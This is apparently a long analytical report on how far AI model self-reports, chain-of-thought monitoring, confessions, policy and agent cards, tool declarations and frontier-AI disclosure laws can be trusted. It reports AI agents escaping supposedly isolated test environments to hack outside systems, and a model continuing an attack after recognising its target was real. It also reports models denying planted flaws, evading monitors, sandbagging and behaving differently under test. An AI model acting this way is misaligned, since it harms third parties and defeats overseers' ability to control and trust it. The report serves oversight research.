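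A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted themselves more accurately than other models trained on the same data could. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. These results suggest that a model has access to information about itself that is not in the record of its behaviour, though it may get this information by working out what it would answer rather than by inspecting itself.

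The result did not extend to knowledge of grammar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore attributes most of the apparent advantage of self-report in that experiment to similarity between models.

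The vendor of Larch can get leads with little effort by asking the model about its tendencies, and an admission would justify a proper test. A denial is much less informative. The copies of Llama in AuditBench had been trained to deny their planted flaws, and the ordinary questions a buyer might ask usually failed to reveal those flaws.

### Thoughts that researchers planted

Most statements about a model's internal state cannot be checked because nobody knows the true state. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by creating the state himself in an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

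1. He recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials would have no injection.
3. He added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered it.
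4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. A grading model counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its few positive reports were informative, but its denials were not. After one injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

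Success also depended on the model knowing what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. A buyer's questions about an unknown flaw are closer to this version of the experiment than to the one with a 20% success rate.

Other researchers have found a similar ability in open models, which allowed them to separate noticing an injection from naming it.

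| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The first two rows come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). They show the highest rate at any layer, counting only coherent answers. For Qwen, the two peaks were at different layers. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, because if the models could dimly perceive the injected concept, their mistakes should resemble it.

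Some of Qwen's apparent detection of injected thoughts may be a tendency to say yes. With the injection settings that worked best, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that at least part of the detection is real. At many other layers, however, Qwen reported injections in another model as often as in itself.

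The Gemma figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026), which traces detection to features that respond to an injection and suppress other features that otherwise produce the answer "no". Before the developers' later training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports were useless as evidence. Training on preferred and rejected answers taught a similar model to tell the two cases apart. Yet suppressing the tendency to refuse raised Gemma's detection rate roughly sixfold, so training may also have taught it to deny states that it can detect. A "no" in a system card could therefore reflect either the model's state or a trained tendency to deny it.

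In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether such reports concern internal states. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Both models may have been responding to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or in their internal states.

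This is the most serious objection to the experiments on open models. It does not settle the matter for Claude, because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy out a sentence while reporting a different word that he had injected over it, so they do not simply confuse the sentence with the injected word. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two interventions apart.

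### What a model can put into words

An honest and capable witness can still report only what it has access to. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a method for finding the representations that a model is ready to express in words. For each layer, a program calculates how a small change in the activations would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current word and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to give a table, J. For any new activations h, the scores

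softmax(W · norm(J h))

rank the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Here W is the model's own table for converting final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. Their method found "halfway", "done", and words about thought and consciousness at intermediate layers. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

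Most of the model's features lie outside this set, so the model may be unable to report much of the processing behind an answer, however honest it is. The method misses concepts that take more than one text fragment to write, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but does not test the larger claims about reasoning.

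### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports the result of such a test. In work reviewed by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts, so a reader who relied on the text alone would usually have missed the cause of the answer.

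Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models relied heavily on this reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

That trend changed because developers began to train models specifically to reason in writing. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that three such models described the influence of hints much more reliably than ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found an improvement, but still found models that gave the same answer to logically opposite questions and justified it with incompatible arguments.

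Newer work measures monitorability, how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Reasoning can be truthful in every sentence and still be hard to monitor because it omits a crucial fact. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

The model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability on standard tests compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI explains that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). In separate tests that gave the model a reason to avoid detection, OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking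 text, and says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Forkast, a trade publication, reports that models' measured ability to control their written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. As a model gains more control over this text, the text becomes less like a by-product of the computation and more like any other statement the model makes.

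The model's design is another possible cause. Astra repeats some of its internal processing before writing anything, and Forkast links this to less legible reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried more that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more honest by rewarding honesty separately from the answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI asked it for a "confession" listing the instructions that applied to the answer and stating whether the answer had followed each one. A second model graded the confession for accuracy and completeness. This grade had no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce that reward.

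On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is easy to misread as the share of violations that it concealed. That share is

P(no confession | violation) = P(violation and no confession) / P(violation).

If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 4.4% of all cases were violations it did not confess, then it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. If it broke them in only a tenth of cases, it failed to confess 44%. A card that reports confessions also needs to give the rate of violations and how often the model confesses to something it did not do.

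In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues argue that confessing should be easier than lying. A model that has cheated on a programming task can show how it cheated, and a grader can check that explanation more easily than it could find the cheating unaided. In one experiment, a model wrote letters, and the same weak grader judged both the letters and the model's confessions. The model became better at fooling the grader about the letters, but its confessions of failure became more reliable, with reliability eventually approaching 100%.

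The method did less well on a test of deliberate underperformance, where training appeared to make the confessions worse. In most failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to keep its score down. This omission matters because motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary error.

OpenAI attributes nearly all missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous. This suggests the model is honest, but a model that misunderstands an instruction can sincerely report that it complied. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer questions honestly and never mention a problem nobody asked about. A chain of thought might reveal such a problem. In their early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although the tests mostly concerned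 hints and biases, for which confessions were not designed.

The work is a small proof of concept. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. A registry could use them as a source of incident reports. If Larch confessed to giving dosing advice, staff could read the conversation to check whether it had.

### When a score describes the test

A model's behaviour during tests can also give a false picture of its properties. Developers' system cards report evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, and some models have scored below their ability on tests. A model can recognise a test without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues found representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" in models during safety tests. Suppressing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the original test had not shown.

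A correctly measured score on a model card may therefore not apply to customers' requests. Suppose Larch recognised 400 of the 500 medical-advice requests as tests and refused them all, but refused only 90 of the other 100. The card would correctly report 490 refusals, or 98%, but the rate in service would be closer to 90% because few customers' messages look like tests.

If a model underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer may apply weaker safeguards than the model needs.

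### Models as sources and graders of their own documentation

Official documents sometimes include a model's self-reports. Anthropic's system cards, for example, have included interviews with the model. Such an interview is a sound record of what the model said under those conditions, and developers could strengthen it by publishing the exact questions and how often the model gave each answer across repeated attempts. Even with these details, the interview would not be evidence that the answers are true.

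Models also grade tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers in Lindsey's experiments while being one of the models tested. This posed little risk because a person could easily check whether an answer named the injected word. The risk is larger when the grader has to judge whether an answer is honest or harmful. Anthropic has also used Claude models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads.

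Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors. If Larch fails to recognize a paragraph about splitting tablets as dosing advice, a copy of Larch will probably grade that paragraph as safe. A third copy that drafts the model card will then describe the test as passed. One error can pass through all three steps, even though they look like separate checks.

Suppose that two graders each miss a fraction m of harmful answers, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The fraction that both miss is

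m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two graders each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both will miss 10 of every 1,000 harmful answers on average. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 55, and if the graders are identical (ρ = 1), both will miss 100. Agreement between two copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

A grader model from another developer should help, but it may not be fully independent. The models whose outputs named OpenAI or Anthropic as their developer were probably trained on text generated by those companies' models, and may have picked up some of the same mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku to grade Qwen and Llama, so at least no model graded itself.

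Checks that do not rely on a language model's judgement are more reliably independent of the model being checked. An ordinary program can count the words in a sentence, and a reviewer can check the payment log to see whether Larch issued a refund. Where the judgement is harder, people can grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the grader passed, because any problems it missed will be among them. If pharmacists read 300 such answers and found no dosing advice, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on missed cases at about 1% of the answers passed, provided the pharmacists made no mistakes.

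## Do machine-readable rules and declarations control a deployed agent?

Larch becomes an agent if the vendor gives it tools for reading customer records, sending emails and paying refunds. Its mistakes can then take effect before anyone reviews them. A payment log, for example, shows a refund only after the money has gone.

An agent's behaviour depends partly on its tool permissions, its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks and the messages other agents send it, none of which are in its weights or in a model card written before deployment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during a security exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt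 of the public ChatGPT product. A single figure on a model card could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for another deployment of the same model.

Several new kinds of governance metadata are meant to cover the deployed agent as well as the model.

### The fields of a Policy Card

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, divides the file that accompanies a deployed agent into ten fields.

| Field | Contents |
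|---|---|
| meta | The card's name, version, owner and dates |
| scope | The application, the people it affects and the jurisdictions |
| applicable_policies | The laws and company policies that apply |
| controls | Rules that allow an action, deny it or send it to a person, with any temporary exceptions |
| obligations | Things the agent must always do in certain conditions, such as recording consent |
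| monitoring | The events to log, how long to keep the logs, the alarms and the schedule of reviews |
| kpis_thresholds | Performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review |
| change_management | Who can change the card, and how to reverse a change |
| assurance_mapping | Links to clauses of the EU AI Act and other frameworks |
| references | Links to model cards, risk assessments and similar documents |

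The controls field contains most of the rules on what the agent may do. In Mavračić's banking example, an agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the payee is not new, the risk score is below 0.70 and a few other conditions hold. A supervisor has to approve a payment if the risk score is higher, or if the payment is £1,000 or more to a new payee. The agent may not make a payment if the customer has failed the identity checks.

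A program can apply such rules exactly, because each condition is a number or a yes-or-no fact, but it cannot supply a rule that the author forgot. None of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of £2,500 to a known payee, which is too large for the first rule and triggers neither of the others. Mavračić's validation software checks the card's format, dates and cross-references, but the checks he lists would not find this gap. The bank would have to decide what happens when no rule applies, and refusing the payment is the safer default.

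Mavračić assigns enforcement partly to gateways, programs that stand between the agent and the bank's systems, and partly to the agent, which would read its own card before acting. Enforcement by the agent relies on the model to obey the card. In a medical example, an agent may propose a routine triage category only if its confidence score is at least 0.8. If the model supplies that score, the rule also relies on the model to report its confidence accurately. The banking card sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end up violating the policy, so Mavračić allows for some failures. The paper contains worked examples but no measurements of deployed agents.

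### Agent cards and tool registries

Agent cards are already in use, though they mostly advertise an agent's abilities. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025, an operator publishes the card at a standard web address, where other agents can read it and decide whether to send the agent work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0. The eight required fields cover the agent's name, description, version, skills, technical capabilities, connection details, and default input and output formats. The optional fields include the publisher's identity, the login requirements and a digital signature. As with a signed model file, the description may be false even if the signature is valid.

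Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They judged only the wording, so an agent with a benign card may still behave badly.

Tools also have declarations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools, and its official registry lists the servers that provide them. Each tool has a name, an input format and usually a description, and its developer can add hints that the tool only reads data or may destroy it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools from the registry and found that these hints were widely used but coarse. A hint can mark a payment tool as destructive, but it gives an agent no way to find out whether a payment that timed out went through, so an agent that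 tries again may pay the same invoice twice.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how accurately tools are described. It used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code on 2,214 servers. Of 17,030 tools with a usable description, 1,907 (11.2%) did not match it, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. The most common fault was a description that listed functions the code lacked. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored files or sending data elsewhere. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

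The true rate may be slightly higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed ones by hand and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. The model had passed about 15,000 tools, so the same miss rate would mean some 380 missed mismatches in total and bring the overall rate to about 13%. The survey covered only servers written in Python, and a small group of servers accounted for most of the mismatches.

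### When a declaration leads to a check

An accurate hint protects a user only if some program acts on it. The server that provides a tool can ask the user to confirm an action, and so can the host, the application that runs the model and forwards its requests. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether either one does.

They estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, 32 have no approval step by default, and a destructive hint made no difference in 39. Some developers appear to rely on the other side, whether server or host, to ask for confirmation. One server skips its own confirmation because, according to its documentation, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

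A server that requests confirmation may still act without the user's answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request confirmation by default, but the request has to reach the user through the host. If the host cannot pass it on, 30 of the tools run anyway, another 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself, and only 38 block the action.

Among pairings of the destructive tools with 25 open-source applications, 60.7% had no enforced human approval. Including seven commercial applications, judged from their documentation, reduced this to 47.5%. These figures reflect default settings, which a careful operator can change. If every application required approval for any tool not marked as safe, the share without enforced approval would fall to 5.4%. However, the share of harmless tools that prompted the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see so many prompts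 may approve them without reading. The remaining unapproved pairs would involve destructive tools whose hints wrongly mark them as safe, so the accuracy of the hints would start to matter.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose the company that uses Larch adopts the rule "this agent may not send customer data outside the company".

As a sentence in the model card, the rule informs buyers and staff, but Larch never receives it. If Larch emails a customer list to a supplier, nothing stops the email. The sentence is still somewhat useful because it gives testers something definite to test and makes clear afterwards that the email was a fault.

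The company could instead put the rule in the system prompt. This makes a violation less likely, but if Larch disregards the rule, the email is still sent. Larch also has to judge what counts as customer data and who is outside the company, and it can get this wrong, for example by forwarding a courier a complaint that still has the customer's medical details at the bottom. Later messages can also outweigh the instruction. During the July episode at OpenAI, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

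To enforce the rule as a permission, the company gives the email account's password to separate software, and Larch can only submit requests to that software. The software refuses to send email to any address outside the company, even if Larch misunderstands or ignores the rule.

That version is too strict for customer service, since customers are outside the company and need their own order details. The company could let the software send a customer's data only to the address on that customer's account. Software can compare addresses reliably, but it may not detect that the message also describes someone else, especially if Larch has paraphrased the record. Limiting what Larch can read is safer. If each conversation opens only one customer's record, Larch has no one else's data to disclose, unless its memory carries some over from earlier conversations.

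A permission also protects data only on the routes it covers. Larch might include a customer's name in a web search, or use a tool that sends its inputs to a third party without declaring it. The company should therefore try to send an invented customer record out through every tool and confirm that each attempt fails.

A Policy Card can state the same rule in a "deny" entry. The entry works as an instruction if only the agent reads it, and as a permission if a gateway applies it to every request.

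### Rules that cannot become permissions

Permissions work well for rules that separate software can apply to one action at a time, using facts it can look up. The software can easily enforce a limit on refund size, a ban on deleting records or, if staff can specify which messages are about doses, a requirement that a pharmacist approve those messages.

"Be fair" is different because fairness usually has to be judged across many decisions. Software cannot tell from one refused refund whether Larch treats some groups of customers worse than others. The company would have to compare refusal rates later, which requires data on the groups and a choice between competing definitions of fairness. Mavračić suggests encoding fairness as a threshold. An alarm when refusal rates diverge would be useful, but by then customers have already been refused. Rates can also be equal when decisions are unfair,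 if the groups' claims differ in merit.

Whether a message breaks the rule "do not mislead" depends on what is true and on what the reader will conclude. Software can block the sentence "your refund has been paid" unless the payment log contains the refund, but it cannot look up whether a selection of true sentences will give a customer a false impression. A classifier could estimate this, but it would miss some misleading messages and block some honest ones, as deception probes do. Mavračić also proposes prohibitions on manipulative behaviour. A company can use these to state its aim and guide its tests, but a "deny" entry does not enable a gateway to recognise manipulation.

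### Declared and actual conditions in July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access | The agents had no internet access and worked separately |
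| Actual | The internet connection was open | The agents bypassed the controls, exchanged messages and reached the internet |
| Earliest known event | April | May |
| Result | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Unauthorised access to Hugging Face and other outside systems |
| Discovery | A review of old test records in July | A security alert on 19 July |

In Anthropic's case, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but nobody had enforced this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the environments. Because of the prompt, the models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. A registry entry reading "internet access: none" would have been just as false, but trying to connect once from inside the environment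 might have exposed the mistake.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

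OpenAI had tested the software that enforced the isolation, but the agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service. A rule enforced by software works without the model's cooperation, but only if the software is sound, and a capable agent may find faults that the testers missed. OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

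### Logs as evidence

Both companies used logs to work out what had happened. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents, which involved six runs, within two days of starting. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI examined its agents' written reasoning, actions and outputs, and published a timeline that begins on 12 May.

The same records had prevented nothing while no one was reading them. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages, and then resumed the tests. By 8 July the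 agents were exchanging messages again.

Outsiders can reconstruct only what they are allowed to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page analysis of the episode. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May.

A log may also be incomplete or altered. If Larch's refund request times out, the log shows the request but not whether the bank paid. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an agent with such access might be able to change any logs stored there. Operators therefore need to keep logs on a system the agent cannot write to, and compare them with outside records, such as the bank's.

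Even a complete log is not enough to predict what an agent will do next. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, depends on how many environments had an open connection and how often the tasks led a model to use it.

A company can turn monitoring into a control by using it to block requests before they go through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects only against attempts the classifier recognises.

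### Finding the owner and cutting off access

Runtime metadata are most useful when staff have to stop an agent quickly. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describe companies with thousands of agents and no clear record of who is accountable for them. They want an inventory with a card for each agent, listing the tools and other systems it interacts with, how autonomously it works, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. With such a record, staff who find an agent sending out customer data would know whom to call and which passwords and access keys to cancel.

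Cancelling an agent's access credentials works even if the model ignores every instruction, because the email service or database will reject its requests. Somebody still needs the authority to cancel them. OpenAI has clarified who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

However, an inventory can list only the access the company knows about, and OpenAI's agents had used credentials that nobody had issued to them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

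## Do registration and disclosure laws have anyone check how a model behaves?

Most of what the public knows about the July 2026 break-ins comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which largely decided what to publish. Several governments now require developers of the largest models to file or publish information about them, even when nothing has gone wrong. Most of these laws require a developer to describe its own tests but do not require anyone else to repeat them.

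### The proposal for a national registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for a national registry of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would describe the developer, the model's size and architecture, its training data, the computing power and hardware used, and the security around the weights. It would also include the developer's own test results and a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release.

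McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that is meant to help officials follow what leading models can do, find the models to which a rule applies, write new rules for particular capabilities, and build their own expertise. Officials could do all of this without confirming that a model behaves as its entry says. The proposal leaves out licences and mandatory standards to keep the burden on developers small, so a developer would mostly report information it already has.

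Companies that use frontier models would do much of the enforcement. They would have to check that the developer had registered the model, much as banks have to check who their customers are, and could be fined for using an unregistered one. Developers who broke the rules would pay a percentage of their turnover. To make checking easy, officials would publish a searchable list and give each registered model a digital certificate and a logo.

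McKernon and colleagues compare this certificate to the one behind the padlock in a web browser. A padlock indicates an encrypted connection to the site named in the address bar, and a fraudulent shop can have one. Similarly, the registry's logo would show only that a developer had filed an entry. McKernon and colleagues also call it a "stamp of approval", which customers could easily take to mean that someone had assessed the model.

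Some of the registers that McKernon and colleagues cite as precedents include outside checks. American officials inspect laboratories that register to handle dangerous pathogens, and European authorities evaluate the safety data that chemical companies submit. The paper also cites Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion after fitting its cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The cars passed the official tests, and the fraud emerged after researchers measured emissions on the road. A registry that stores only developers' results would have the same weakness if a model detected tests and behaved differently during them.

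McKernon and colleagues propose leaving the monitoring of models after release to developers at first. Developers would report which safety measures they track, what level triggers a response, and what the response is. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that this gives governments less oversight and that developers might doctor or withhold information. They want governments to monitor models more directly once national standards exist.

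### New York's register of companies

New York has created a register of companies rather than models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

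*Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to file a registration statement giving its names, offices, main owners and three contacts. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The listed contents include nothing about a model's weights, test results or behaviour. A company that files false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the error. A full year at that rate would cost $365,000, which is 0.07% of the minimum revenue for a large developer.

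Information about the models goes into other documents.

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results |
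| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers, normally every three months | The state office, in confidence | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Incident report | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | The state office, in confidence | What happened and why it qualifies |

A developer can meet the second duty with a system card or model card, so these cards can now have legal consequences. The RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

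These rules leave several gaps. The ban on false statements about risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only large ones. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Customers cannot sue under the Act. The Act's definition of "catastrophic" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

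A false claim that Larch never gives dosing advice would therefore fall outside the Act, even if the vendor had used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. A customer would have to rely on remedies under the contract or consumer-protection law, which the Act leaves in place.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify if it injured nobody and involved no such deception.

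DIGIT, the state office that implements the Act, has to review the incident reports developers submit, but the Act does not require it to repeat developers' tests. A developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, which is a weaker duty than having to hire one.

New York is also creating the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, to independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its evaluations could give the state evidence that does not come from developers. However, the Act's disclosure and reporting duties do not require companies to give the centre their model weights or unreleased models. Without an agreement, the centre could test only what ordinary customers can access.

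### California and Illinois

New York based much of its law on California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

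Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot compare them with the public reports. When Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* appeared, the office had not released its official reporting system and was directing developers to an interim contact.

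The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state Attorney General's suspicions. Of these sources, an employee is the most likely to know that a company skipped a test it claims to have run. The law lets covered employees sue employers who retaliate against them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

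Senator Scott Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained a section on outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener left audits out of SB 53. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. State lawmakers would still have to enact them.

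Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three state laws to require annual audits of large frontier developers by an independent third party, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the audits as checks of safety compliance. Such an audit checks whether the company followed its rules, which may not involve any new tests of the model.

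### Europe and China

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the Union.

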